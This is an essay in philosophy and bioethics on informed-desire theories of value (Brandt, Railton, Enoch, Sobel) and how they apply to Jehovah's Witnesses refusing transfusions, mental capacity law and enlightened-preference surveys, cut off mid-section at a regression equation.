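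She need not actually do any of this, because Brandt asks only what would happen if she did.

Brandt excluded the influences in step 4 because each could bring in somebody's values. If the woman's brother calls her fear silly and it then fades, his opinion may have caused the change. Without such influences, any change comes from the facts and her own psychology, which is why Brandt considered the process value-free. His sorting rule also seems to meet Wright's independence condition, since anyone can look up whether zoologists accept a claim about dogs without knowing what the woman ought to want.

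Sennett finds the list of exclusions arbitrary because Brandt allows vividness, repetition and good timing, which are not facts or logic either. Some therapies combine facts with relaxation, which may help people take in information, so the research doesn't show what the facts would do alone. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, adds that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. Picturing a gentle spaniel for the fiftieth time may reduce the woman's fear without giving her any reason that she lacked after the first.

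### A widow's prayers

Suppose a widow prays every evening for her dead husband. She wants his soul to be at peace, and she wants this for its own sake. The table shows what she could bring to mind under Brandt's rule.

| Statement | May she use it? |
|---|---|
| Brain activity stops when a person dies | Yes, as accepted science |
| Her grandmother taught her to pray for the dead when she was five | Yes, since relatives can confirm it |
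| Her church teaches that prayer helps the dead | Yes, as a fact about the church |
| Prayer helps the dead | No |
| She felt her husband near her last night | Yes, as a fact about her feelings |
| He was near her last night | No |
| Nothing of a person survives death | No, unless someone counts this as accepted science |

The widow's reasons for believing that prayer helps are her church's teaching, her priest's word and what she feels when she prays. Under Brandt's rule, these count only as facts about what people teach, say and feel. The priest's word is not public evidence, and his standing is a form of prestige, which Brandt also rules out as an influence. So she may dwell on the fact that she picked up the habit as a small child, but not on the thought that God hears her. Brandt's rule about public evidence excludes her belief before anyone examines her desire.

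The effect on the desire is less certain. It may fade once she has thought often enough about brains and childhood habits. It may also survive, since the list includes no statement that her husband is beyond help. Or she may have learned it so early that no fact could change it. Brandt would then call the desire rational because it withstands the facts, which is probably not a reason she would welcome.

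If the widow's priest ran the same test but also admitted whatever scripture teaches, she would vividly imagine God hearing her, night after night, and her desire would probably grow stronger. Her beliefs and values are the same in both versions, which differ only in the rule for what the test admits.

### A standard of evidence or a value judgment

Brandt's defenders can say that the rule about public evidence is only a standard of evidence. It does not mention religion, and it equally excludes a gambler's hunch about a horse. The widow relies on the same standard in most of her life. To find out whether a well was safe, she would trust a laboratory over a neighbor's dream. Railton (1986) offers a philosophical basis for this answer in *Moral Realism*. He says that how well a belief is supported can depend on an external criterion, such as whether the method behind it reliably leads to truth,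 and a method's reliability does not depend on anyone's wishes.

The same article also supports the opposite answer. Railton treats forming beliefs as one activity among others, so if people's reasons for acting depend on their ends, their reasons for forming beliefs in a particular way do too. A. J. Ayer had held that people can argue about morals only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton replies that "argument is possible on scientific questions only if some system of values is presupposed." He also allows that some ends, perhaps including religious ones, may conflict with reliable methods of inquiry. The widow might think it far worse to abandon a husband who needs her prayers than to pray for one who no longer exists. If so, she has a reason not to wait for public evidence. This is the problem of inductive risk again, but the pediatrician could give the father an estimate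 of the probability of autism, while there is no agreed estimate of the probability that the widow's husband needs her prayers.

Both answers are partly right, because Railton separates how well supported a belief is from whether a person has reason to hold it. A believer and an atheist could agree that the widow's belief lacks public support. But Brandt also needs to claim that beliefs without public support should play no part in deciding which desires are rational, and the believer and the atheist would disagree about that. Public evidence has a good record on questions that people can check publicly, but that record doesn't show whether private experience is worthless on other questions.

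So if the widow's desire faded and an idealizer called it irrational, the idealizer would be taking the atheist's side on the point in dispute. The idealizer could avoid this by reporting only what the widow would want if she relied on publicly supported beliefs. The widow could accept that report as accurate and go on praying. But such a report isn't enough for doctors whose patients refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, because the doctors must decide whether to treat them.

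Relying on the science of the day also causes a problem. Many Victorian doctors blamed disease on bad air, so a Victorian's aversion to sleeping with the window open might have passed Brandt's test then but would fail today. That is tolerable in a test meant for people with limited knowledge. Disagreement between current scientific authorities, such as that between the CDC and the WHO committee about vaccines and autism, is more troublesome because someone must decide whose science counts as accepted.

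### Desires that no fact can shift

An alcoholic who has lost his family and his job may know exactly what drink is doing to him and still crave it as much as ever. Because the craving survives the facts, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett thinks this refutes the theory. He points out that severely psychotic patients would do even better on Brandt's test, since facts barely affect their desires and nearly all of those desires would pass. Brandt could reply that he was writing about people who function normally, but Sennett notes that many such people have a habit or obsession that no information will change.

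Piper traces the problem to a circularity in Brandt's account of relevance. Information is relevant to a desire if and only if it affects that desire. So if medical research on liver damage doesn't change the drinker's craving, it is, as Piper says, irrelevant by definition, and nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant facts.

The charge of circularity is a weaker objection than the example. Brandt defines relevance by an item's effect, and an experimenter could test for that effect without first knowing whether the item is relevant. The definition therefore doesn't leave anything undefined or fix the result in advance. But it means Brandt can't say the drinker ought to be moved by what he knows.

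Brandt could say so only by adding a standard for how people should respond to facts. Piper explains this alternative using John Stuart Mill's view that the higher pleasures are those that most people familiar with both kinds prefer. On a "democratic" reading, a pleasure is higher because the majority prefers it, while on an "elite" reading, experienced people prefer it because they can see that it is higher. Brandt's test is democratic because a desire counts as rational just if it survives exposure to the facts. An elite version, Piper writes, would require people to recognize that a desire is rational independently of whether it survives.

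An elite version of the test could classify the craving as irrational, but the person applying it would already have to know which desires are rational. Wright's morally suitable judge raises the same problem. Brandt avoided this problem, but as a result he had to accept his verdict on the alcoholic.

Sennett suggests a simpler solution, which is to drop Brandt's assumption that every desire is either rational or irrational. Desires that the facts would weaken are irrational, those that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and those they would not affect are neither. The drinker's craving and the widow's ingrained wish would both be non-rational. This describes the two cases better than Brandt does, but an idealizer who wants to know what the drinker really values would still have to decide how to treat a non-rational craving.

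### Two vivid pictures of one fact

Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" representation of each fact, which implies that there is only one. In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), J. David Velleman objected that people can represent the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what they want. Someone therefore has to choose which representation to use.

Suppose the drinker has a one in ten chance of dying from drink within ten years. He could imagine ten men like himself and concentrate either on the one in the coffin or on the nine still alive at a birthday party. Both pictures are accurate, and he can make either as vivid as he likes, but the first might put him off drinking while the second might reassure him.

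An idealizer who chooses the picture of the coffin because it makes him want to stop is assuming the answer. If she says the coffin gives the danger its proper weight, she has judged how much a one in ten chance of death should matter, which is a question about his values. More information won't help her, because the two pictures contain the same information. In this respect Velleman's problem is worse than the choice between calling sows "confined" and "housed", where the idealizer could add the details each side had left out.

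She could have the drinker go through both pictures and report only the desires that come out the same. This is probably the best she can do. It gives a result for many everyday desires, such as wanting milk that has gone sour, which nobody would want however it was described. But when the two pictures lead to different desires, she has to report that the facts alone do not determine what he would want.

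Piper raises a broader objection to the idea that the test is value-free. She argues that Brandt assumes thinking is worth more than intuition or emotion, and that analyzing oneself is worth more than expressing oneself spontaneously. A person who falls in love, dances or prays without examining why has done nothing wrong, but Brandt will not call her desires rational unless they could withstand examination. Piper does not consider this a serious fault, because she thinks people cannot have a rational discussion unless they value scrutiny to this degree.

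That is a good reply to anyone who argues against Brandt, since arguing is a kind of scrutiny. It is less convincing when an idealizer applies the test to someone who never joined the argument. The drinker and his doctor probably both think he should examine his craving, so the assumption doesn't favor either of them. But a contemplative nun may believe that analyzing devotion destroys it. If her desire for a life of prayer faded under repeated analysis, Brandt would see that as a fault in the desire, while she would blame the analysis.

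### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton also uses informed desires, but he asks what a fully informed and fully rational version of the person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a man named Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. According to Railton, that makes clear liquids good for Lonnie.

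The difference matters in the widow's case. An adviser who knew that prayer does nothing for the dead might not want to pray, but might still want the actual widow to keep wanting to, because prayer comforts her and she will never know what he knows. So correcting a belief need not remove the desire that rests on it. But the adviser has to weigh her comfort against her wish not to be mistaken, and he is supposed to use her values to do it. An idealizer who doesn't know how the widow would weigh them may use her own values instead of the widow's.

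Railton does not limit his adviser to the science of the day either. The adviser knows whether God hears the widow, so the definition of what is good for her doesn't need a rule about public evidence. But an actual person trying to guess what the adviser would say still needs such a rule, because she has to decide what to assume about God.

*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025, *Organon F*) asks how anyone could know what Railton's adviser would choose. In its example, David is miserable in a foreign country. He thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If listening to music is good for David in itself, the informed David would presumably want him to want to go to the festival. Zhuang sees three possibilities, all bad for Railton.

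- Perhaps we can't know what the adviser would choose unless we already know that music is good for David. Then, Zhuang argues, what is good for David rests on what David thinks is good for him, and the account may be circular.
- Perhaps we know because David already loves music. Then his good depends on his present desires and is not the independent fact that Railton promised. This would also leave out people who have never heard music but would love it.
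- Perhaps we know because David would come to love music once he was informed. But if the actual David feels nothing for music now, it is unclear why the tastes of his informed self should give him a reason to go.

Zhuang argues that the informed Lonnie's choice seems obvious only because we want to be healthy ourselves and assume that Lonnie does too.

The charge of circularity fails against Railton's definition. He defines what makes something good for David, and that can be a fact about how David's mind would respond to information even if nobody can find it out. Zhuang considers this defense and answers that the account still contains personal desires it does not explain. That may be a weakness, but leaving a desire unexplained is different from defining it in terms of itself.

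The argument is much stronger as a warning to people who use such procedures. Someone who predicts the adviser's choice by assuming that David shares her own tastes will conclude that David, properly informed, wants what she wants. She could use a better method, based on Railton's account of how people learn. Lonnie might happen to drink clear liquids one day, feel better, and gradually come to want them when he is ill. Similarly, she could play David some music and see whether he likes it. His response would be evidence about the adviser that does not come from her own values. The widow cannot run a comparable experiment, because nothing she could try would show whether her husband had benefited.

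### Whether subjectivists have a reason to idealize

David Enoch's objection to idealization applies to both Brandt and Railton. In *Why idealize?* (2005), Enoch considers four reasons that subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, might give for preferring informed desires to actual ones. One is that informed desires are a more reliable guide to what is good, which he answers with a comparison to charging a watch. He rejects two of the other three.

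Subjectivists might say that informed desires fit our convictions about what is good for people better than actual desires do. Enoch replies that one could construct many theories to fit the same convictions, so a theory needs some other attraction. Subjectivists might also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options more fully when they are unsure what would be good for them. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe there is an independent truth about value to discover, which subjectivists deny. Finally, subjectivists might admit that they are revising ordinary ideas about value rather than describing them. Enoch concedes that his argument does not defeat this version. Brandt said openly that he was replacing the word "good", so he is among the philosophers least vulnerable to the objection. Sobel makes this point about revisionary theories generally.

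Sobel himself answers that a desire based on a false picture is for the thing as the person wrongly imagines it, not for the thing she will get. He quotes Sidgwick's requirement that the person have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Enoch thinks a theory that departs from actual desires makes a person's good alien to her. Sobel finds this implausible, because visitors to a town happily ask locals which restaurants are good and do not feel that the desires they form in response belong to someone else.

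This gives subjectivists a reason to idealize, but they also need a reason to choose one set of ideal conditions over another. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein argued that anyone making this choice has to look at the results, and so has to rely on some independent standard of what people have reason to do. Sobel says subjectivists can choose whichever conditions give the person the most accurate understanding of her options.

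Sobel's standard of accuracy fits Brandt's conditions fairly well. The woman who fears dogs needs a vivid idea of what dogs are like, but she would learn nothing about them from a prize for patting one. Accuracy therefore explains why Brandt kept vividness and excluded rewards, a choice Sennett had thought arbitrary. It explains repetition less well, because once the woman fully understands that the spaniel is gentle, reviewing that fact another forty times changes her feelings without improving her understanding.

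Brandt's verdict on the alcoholic is good evidence against Enoch's suspicion of rigged conditions, at least in Brandt's case, because anyone rigging the test would have made sure that the craving failed. Piper gives some evidence for the suspicion in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, where she observes that Brandt wanted to defend benevolent desires as rational and could do so only by predicting how they would fare. If he had made rationality depend on what repeated reflection *will* do to a desire, rather than what it *would* do, he would have had to wait for the results. A hypothetical test leaves more room for a hopeful guess, but that does not prove he designed the test to favor benevolence.

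Sobel admits that perhaps nobody can supply a perfect forecast. In earlier work, he pointed out that a person cannot sample all her possible first kisses, because after one of them she is no longer someone who has never been kissed. An idealizer can often use less than a perfect forecast, since someone choosing between two jobs does not need to have lived every possible career.

The widow's case is harder because understanding her option accurately requires knowing whether prayer helps her husband. Her priest and an atheist would each say that his own list of facts gives her that understanding. Sobel's standard explains why her beliefs should be accurate, but an idealizer cannot use it to determine which list is accurate.

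## Patients who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds

An idealizer can report what the widow would want if she relied on public evidence without stopping her from praying, but a doctor whose patient is bleeding has to either give her blood or withhold it. Doctors have faced this choice for generations when treating Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination with over nine million members. The denomination explains in *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* (2026) that Witnesses want good medical care and do not practice faith healing, but their religion has long told them to refuse blood. In *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Gregory Bock cites an estimate that roughly a thousand Witnesses die each year because they refuse it.

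### Four beliefs behind one refusal

Suppose that in June 2026 a Witness named Ruth is bleeding heavily after an operation and refuses a transfusion of red cells. She believes that

- a transfusion would probably save her life;
- scripture forbids it;
- God exists and will act on her obedience;
- obedience matters more than survival.

Ruth's belief about survival is factual, and it is true. *Objective Standards of Medical Judgment* discusses a similar patient and treats that patient's prognosis with and without blood as a scientific fact. Ruth and her doctor agree on her own prognosis, so a doctor who corrected only medical errors would find nothing to correct.

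A patient's belief that obedience matters more than survival is a value. Many nonreligious people also put something above their own survival, such as their children's safety.

Ruth's belief about God concerns how things are, so it is a factual error if there is no God. But nobody can show this to her satisfaction, and Brandt's rule about public evidence would exclude the belief without refuting it. If the belief were replaced, Ruth could still rank obedience to God above survival, but the ranking would never affect her decisions because she would no longer believe there was a God to obey. An atheist idealizer could then truthfully say that he had left her values alone.

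Ruth's belief about scripture is an interpretation of a text, and it raises several kinds of question. Bock lists the passages that Witnesses rely on: Genesis and Leviticus forbid eating blood, and in Acts the apostles tell new believers to abstain from it. Anyone can check what the verses contain, and historians can investigate whether their writers were thinking only of food and sacrifice. It is harder to settle whether a rule about eating covers transfusions, because that depends on how a believer should extend an old command to a new technique. Witnesses also hold that people need their Governing Body, the group that leads the denomination, to interpret the Bible. A historian could correct Ruth about ancient diets without changing her view of who may interpret scripture.

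| Idealizer | Belief replaced | What Ruth would then want |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow Witness | None | No transfusion |
| A Catholic doctor | Scripture forbids it | A transfusion, with her faith in God intact |
| An atheist doctor | God exists and will act on her obedience | A transfusion |
| A doctor who puts survival first | Obedience matters more than survival | A transfusion, though she would think she was disobeying God |

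The Catholic and the atheist both conclude that Ruth really wants the blood, but each corrects a belief that the other would leave alone or correct differently, so their agreement is weak evidence for that conclusion. The doctor who puts survival first has the worst claim to have discovered her values, because he has replaced one of them.

### When the church changed its reading

On September 18, 2026, the Governing Body announced that accepting red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person is a matter of personal conscience. Witnesses must still refuse whole blood. *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products but keep ban on whole-blood transfusions* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WPLG, calls this the year's second revision of the teaching. *Why Jehovah's Witnesses Said No to Transfusions (And What Just Changed)* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in March,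 Witnesses were allowed to store their own blood and receive it back. Since laboratories almost always separate donated blood into its components, the new policy covers most of what a hospital would offer Ruth.

The denomination's reason is that the Bible contains nothing about such decisions. The text has not changed since June, so Ruth's belief that it forbade red cells was mistaken by the standard her leaders now apply.

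Dissident Witnesses had been making a similar argument since at least the 1990s. A former elder who wrote under the name Lee Elder pointed out that the leadership already let members accept fractions of blood. He argued that if scripture allows those, it can also allow a transfusion of whole blood. The Governing Body has now extended its reasoning about fractions to the four main components, though not to whole blood. A dissident could still ask why a Witness may receive the four components separately but not together. A defender of the policy could answer that the command in Acts mentions blood but not products made from it.

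Whether an idealizer could fairly have corrected Ruth's belief in June depends on why she held it. If she thought the verses themselves ruled out red cells, she would have wanted to know the dissidents' argument. But she may have refused because she trusts the Governing Body as Christ's appointed interpreter. In that case, she was right about what it taught in June, and she would have been free to accept the blood in September.

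Her doctor could have asked her which it was, and told her that some Witnesses read the passages differently. That would have left her faith and priorities alone and let her decide for herself. He should have done it in private, though. Bock quotes the physician Osamu Muramoto, who reported that Witnesses were strongly discouraged from discussing critical religious questions with outsiders and could be expelled for it.

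### Savulescu and Momeyer on rational belief

In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer start from the ordinary practice of informed consent and argue that doctors should do more than supply information.

1. Doctors give patients information because it helps them hold true beliefs about their treatment.
2. Holding true beliefs makes patients more autonomous.
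3. People who reason badly may have the right information and still not arrive at true beliefs.
4. So doctors who have reason to inform their patients also have reason to help them think rationally.

The two philosophers do not require the patient's choice to be rational. A smoker who knows what cigarettes are doing to him may choose irrationally without having an irrational belief. But they want doctors to care about how well patients reason and to help them deliberate, rather than "abandon their patients to irrationality" by reciting the risks and accepting whatever the patient says next. They propose that doctors discuss the decision with Ruth, not that they transfuse her by force.

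They find two faults in the Witnesses' reasoning. One is that the Witnesses do not respond to evidence, since their literal reading ignores the texts' historical setting, their writers' varied aims, and the inconsistencies between books. The other is that the Witnesses contradict themselves by refusing blood while drinking wine as the blood of Jesus, and by following a strict rule although St. Paul taught believers to live by faith and not as slaves to the law.

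Bock has good answers to the charge of contradiction. Witnesses regard the wine as a symbol and do not believe it turns into blood. In the passage Savulescu and Momeyer cite, Paul was arguing against teachers who wanted converts to be circumcised, and he gave many moral rules elsewhere. He also helped deliver the message in Acts about abstaining from blood. Here an outsider found an inconsistency partly because he supplied a premise that the believers do not hold.

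The charge about evidence is harder to answer. Bock says that people may reasonably hold some beliefs firmly and defer to authorities they trust, as scientists keep a theory that has a few anomalies and patients defer to specialists. He doubts that any evidence could persuade a Witness to give up the teaching on blood unless it came from God or the afterlife. In 2026 an announcement from the Governing Body changed much of the teaching, although a Witness might say that the announcement came indirectly from God. Bock concedes that a religion that expels people for discussing their beliefs with outsiders is not rational. This test is useful because it concerns how believers handle criticism, so an outsider can apply it without knowing whether God exists.

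Bock mainly objects to making rationality a condition of valid consent. He thinks that any workable standard would impose the dominant culture's beliefs on everyone else, and that even respectable theories contain inconsistencies, such as physicists' treatment of light as both wave and particle. The example is poor, since quantum theory describes light consistently, but the worry about imposing beliefs is sound. When Savulescu and Momeyer complain that Witnesses read the Bible too literally, they assume that scholarly methods are the right way to find out what God commands, which Ruth disputes.

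The objection weakens Savulescu and Momeyer's recommendations less, because they describe rational belief as an ideal to guide practice. A doctor can pursue that ideal by talking to Ruth and still accept her refusal. Savulescu and Momeyer mainly disagree with Bock about whether her refusal is less her own if her beliefs are irrational. They think irrational beliefs limit a person's autonomy, whereas Bock wants to equate autonomy with simple competence.

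### A false belief and a decision of one's own

*Informed consent autonomy false beliefs and ignorance*, an article in *Social Philosophy and Policy*, goes further than Bock and denies that a false belief makes a person less autonomous. Its main example is Seamus, who grew up in Scotland, knew raccoons only from cartoons, and thought they were a few inches long. When he saw ordinary raccoons in America, he called the police to report monsters.

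Seamus was wrong about raccoons, but nobody else made his decision. According to the article, autonomy means directing oneself, so whether Seamus was autonomous depends on facts about him, not on the size of raccoons. By contrast, a doctor who lies about a drug's side effects to get a patient to take it has taken over the patient's decision. By this reasoning, Ruth's refusal of blood and a Catholic's acceptance of it are both autonomous whether or not God exists, although at least one of them is wrong about the Bible.

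On the article's account, consent requires more than making one's own decision. Suppose a patient believes for religious reasons that nobody should deliberately break human skin. She agrees to a lung biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat, but a surgeon cuts her open while she is unconscious. She made her own decision, but she did not consent to what happened. Similarly, if Ruth agreed to an injection without knowing that it contained something she refuses on religious grounds, she would not have consented to it.

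This gives doctors a way to sort some beliefs without judging the patient's religion. Ruth's convictions determine which facts are important to her, and the doctor corrects her mistakes about those facts. He has to tell her what is in the syringe because she cares about it, even if he thinks her reason for caring is nonsense. The circularity is harmless because he relies only on her present values and does not have to know what she would value after correction.

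The argument about Seamus plausibly explains whose decision it was to call the police. But the call clearly didn't reflect his informed wishes, since he would never have made it if he had known how big raccoons are. So Ruth's doctor can have a good reason to respect her refusal even if he thinks she would have chosen differently with true beliefs.

### The legal test of capacity

English law also gives priority to the patient's actual decision. In *HE v Hospital NHS Trust and Another* (2003), Mr Justice Munby described a competent adult's right to refuse treatment as absolute. American courts have ruled similarly. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) recounts the case of Bernice Brooks, a Witness whose doctors transfused her after a court appointed a conservator to consent for her. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that authorization in 1965.

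The outcome then depends on who counts as competent. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that every adult has capacity. Anyone who disputes this must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the person lacks it.

1. The person cannot make the decision. Section 3 of the Act, headed *Inability to make decisions*, covers anyone who is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision.
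2. The inability results from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions. Causes include dementia, mental illness, confusion and drugs.

Ruth easily passes the test for capacity. She understands that she may die without blood, remembers this, considers it, and gives her answer. To "weigh" a fact here means being able to take it into account when deciding, and the Act does not specify how much weight the risk of death should get. Even if her decision is unwise, that does not make her incapable of deciding.

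The Act does not mention belief, but for years judges assumed that a patient must believe information to understand it. *Premature consent and patient duties* reports a distinction that separates the two. A patient *has been informed* once she understands what the doctor told her, but she *is informed* only if she also believes it. Doctors can make sure she understands by explaining clearly, but whether she believes them is partly up to her.

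The Court of Appeal rejected the judges' assumption in 2024, in the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, who had died the year before. She was 19 and had a rare mitochondrial disease. Her doctors said that she was dying and proposed palliative care. She did not believe them and wanted to try an experimental treatment in North America. She said she wanted to "die trying to live". In August 2023 Mrs Justice Roberts ruled that Thirumalesh lacked capacity because a person who does not believe reliable information cannot weigh it.

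Thirumalesh's parents appealed and won. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, whose author represented the charity Mind in the appeal, reproduces much of the judgment. Lady Justice King traced the supposed requirement that a patient believe the information to a misreading of an earlier case, *Re MB*. She held that disbelief may be a sign that a patient cannot understand or weigh the information, but judges may not treat it as proof. Two psychiatrists thought Thirumalesh capable, she had no identified mental illness, and the presumption of capacity stood.

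### Ms T's evil blood

A judge reached a different result for a patient whose refusal at first looks much like Ruth's. Mr Justice Charles (2004), in *NHS Trust v T*, considered the case of Ms T, a 37-year-old woman with borderline personality disorder who repeatedly cut herself and lost so much blood that she needed emergency transfusions. In January 2004 she signed an advance directive refusing them, and she wrote that she knew she might die. She said she was trapped in a cycle of cutting and transfusion that she could no longer endure. She also believed that her blood was evil and would make healthy blood evil when the two mixed, which would make her more likely to commit evil acts.

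Psychiatrists disagreed about whether she had capacity. One who saw her in 2001 called some of her ideas slightly odd but thought she had capacity because she fully understood the treatment, its risks and the consequences of refusing it. Her psychiatrist in 2004 thought she was in a continuous state of disordered thinking and lacked capacity. Charles agreed with the 2004 psychiatrist and declared that doctors could lawfully transfuse her. The ruling was interim, made before the 2005 Act and with more expert evidence still to come.

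Charles relied on *Re MB*, in which the Court of Appeal had said that a competent woman may refuse treatment for religious reasons, irrational reasons or no reason at all. The court also suggested that the case might be different if her decision rested on a misperception of reality, such as "the blood is poisoned because it is red". Charles thought Ms T's belief was of this kind.

The comparison is inexact because a laboratory can test blood for poison but not for evil. "Evil" is a moral word, and if Ms T had meant only that she felt morally tainted, nobody could have shown her to be mistaken about her blood. But she also claimed that a larger volume of blood would make her more dangerous. That is a factual claim about cause and effect, so Charles was right to find a factual error somewhere in her reasoning.

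Falsity still doesn't explain why judges treat Ms T so differently from a Witness. Bock quotes the anthropologist Richard Singelenberg, who found that Witness publications used to stress that blood donors were of dubious character and that their evil qualities could pass into the believer. Bock doubts that this was the main reason for the ban. But a Witness who did refuse blood for that reason would hold a belief very close to Ms T's, and an English judge would very probably have respected the refusal.

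### Why a shared belief is not a delusion

Psychiatrists draw much the same line when they define a delusion. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes it as a false belief about external reality that someone holds firmly despite what almost everyone else thinks and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition excludes beliefs that others in the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A false belief that involves a value judgment counts as a delusion only if the judgment is too extreme to be credible.

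Bock describes a blunter version from Charles Culver and Bernard Gert's *Philosophy in Medicine* (1982). They hold that religious beliefs can never be irrational, because more than one person holds them and irrationality is a sign of something wrong with an individual.

In the Thirumalesh case, the psychiatrist likewise accepted that the patient's beliefs about her illness were false, but did not call them delusions, because they had an understandable basis in the views of people she loved and trusted. Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore (2025), in *Wish to die trying to live*, agree that a shared belief is less likely to come from a disorder, although they admit that a whole group can be deluded. They point out that if Thirumalesh lacked capacity because of her belief, then so would any relative who believed the same thing and faced the same choice.

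It is reasonable to give weight to how many people share a belief, because people can learn a shared belief from one another. Ruth learned hers from her congregation, just as a Catholic learns a different one, and that fully explains why she holds it. Nobody taught Ms T that her blood was evil, so her psychiatrists had to look for another explanation, and they already knew she was ill.

But how many people share a belief is only a clue to what caused it. If Ms T had found a hundred people online who thought their own blood was evil, she would not have been any healthier. A person can also reach an unusual religious conviction alone while healthy. The Witnesses' teaching on blood did not yet exist in 1944. Someone who refused a transfusion that year because of Acts 15 would have had no denomination that shared his belief, though his reading of the verse might have been the same one that millions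 later accepted.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v RC* describes a 2014 case about a 23-year-old prisoner with a serious personality disorder who had harmed himself several times and bled heavily. He resembled Ms T in these respects, but he was also a Witness and had made an advance decision refusing treatment. His illness explained the bleeding, but he refused the transfusion because of his religion. The judge found that he had capacity to refuse blood.

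### Four possible standards

An idealizer could draw on these cases to sort beliefs by whether they are false, supported by evidence, caused by an illness, or shared by other people.

| | Ruth | Ms T | Sudiksha Thirumalesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the belief false? | Disputed | Yes, at least in part | Yes, according to her doctors |
| Does public evidence support it? | No | No | No |
| Did an illness produce it? | No | Yes, according to her psychiatrist | No psychiatric illness identified |
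| Do others hold it? | Yes, many Witnesses | Apparently not | Yes, her family |
| Does the law leave the decision to her? | Yes | No | Yes, as the appeal judges held after her death |

In theory, falsity is the strongest reason to correct a belief when idealizing a person's values. Philosophers began idealizing desires because people with false beliefs often fail to get what they want. Testing for falsity works well for Thirumalesh's beliefs about his prognosis, because doctors have evidence about it. It works badly for Ruth, because a doctor would have to take a side on whether God exists.

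A doctor who uses a standard of public evidence doesn't have to claim to know the truth, and can apply the same standard to every patient, whatever her religion. But the standard would count against all three patients, and against any Catholic or Muslim whose treatment decision depended on faith. Savulescu later proposed that parents deciding for a child should have a plausible conception of reality, and Bock makes the same complaint about that requirement, which in practice only a naturalistic outlook would satisfy.

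Wellesley and colleagues add that patients' values partly shape what they believe. Thirumalesh's hope of surviving affected her view of her chances, so a doctor who insisted that she accept the official odds might override something she cared about. This is a good reason to let her decide, but a weaker reason to leave her belief uncorrected when idealizing her values, because someone who badly wants to live has strong reason to want accurate odds, even if they are unwelcome.

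Asking whether an illness produced the belief has a major advantage over the other standards because it does not require settling the dispute about religion. An atheist psychiatrist and a devout one can agree that Ms T was ill and that Ruth is not. It is also unfair to treat a symptom as one of a person's commitments.

Dismissing a belief as a product of illness is circular if the belief is also the main evidence of the illness. Ms T's psychiatrist wrote that her belief in evil blood "in itself represents disordered thinking". Everyone accepted her diagnosis, she had a long history of self-harm, and another psychiatrist had reported that she heard voices, so her own psychiatrist was not quite reasoning in a circle. But the diagnosis alone did not show that she was unable to weigh the risk of death, and on that point he and the judge both relied on how strange the belief was. An idealizer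 can reduce the problem by looking for evidence other than the belief's content, such as whether the belief began with the illness or fades when the illness does.

A psychiatrist's letter from 2001 shows how easily a patient's decision can determine whether she is judged to have the capacity to make it. Ms T had agreed to a transfusion after talking to him. He wrote that if she had refused and been in imminent danger of dying, he would probably have concluded that she temporarily lacked capacity. Her state of mind would have been the same whether she agreed or refused.

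Causes of a refusal other than illness can matter too. In 1992 the Court of Appeal upheld the transfusion of a young woman partly because her mother had unduly influenced her refusal, according to Global Health Rights' *In re T*. Muramoto argued that the threat of expulsion from the congregation was also coercive. Donald Ridley, a Witness, replied that people who freely join an organization cannot reject its rules and expect to remain members in good standing. That is a fair point about membership, but a doctor still needs to know whether Ruth refuses blood out of conviction or for fear of losing her friends, and he can find out only by speaking to her alone.

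A belief's social standing is the easiest standard to apply, because a doctor can check whether a congregation shares the belief faster than he can investigate its causes. It also protects religious minorities from doctors who find their teachings absurd. Used alone, though, it makes a person's real values depend on how many others agree with her and on when she is assessed. It is better used as a quick sign that illness isn't causing the belief.

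Once a judge finds that a patient lacks capacity, doctors must act in her best interests, and the question of what she really wants arises again. Charles gave Ms T's belief about evil blood no weight at this stage. An idealizer could have treated it more carefully by correcting the belief and keeping the value behind it, her wish not to do evil. Had she known that a transfusion would not make her dangerous, she would have lost that reason for refusing. But she had also said that she could no longer bear the cycle of cutting and transfusion, which Charles discounted mainly because she had told her psychiatrist that she was otherwise fairly well. Her second reason for refusing did not depend on any mistake about her blood, so she might still have refused after correcting every false belief about it.

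## Surveys that estimate what better-informed citizens would want

Ruth's doctor can ask her why she refuses blood, but nobody can have that conversation with every citizen of a country. Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, faced this problem in *Furman v. Georgia*, a 1972 death penalty case. He thought the court should consider what Americans would say about capital punishment if they knew the facts, and he expected that most would reject it. Researchers have since drawn three testable claims from his opinion: people support the death penalty because they know little about it, information makes them support it less, and information has little effect on those who want retribution.

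Political scientists use surveys to estimate what people would want if they knew more, and they call the results enlightened or fully informed preferences. Some theorists define a person's interests as these preferences. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (Althaus 2003) quotes Jane Mansbridge's version, which requires perfect information, including what people would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. No survey can measure that, so researchers usually use a short quiz about politics instead.

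### How the estimate works

The researcher asks people whether they support a policy, tests their knowledge, and records traits such as income and education. She then fits an equation to the answers:

yᵢ = a + b·Kᵢ + c·Dᵢ + d·Kᵢ·Dᵢ

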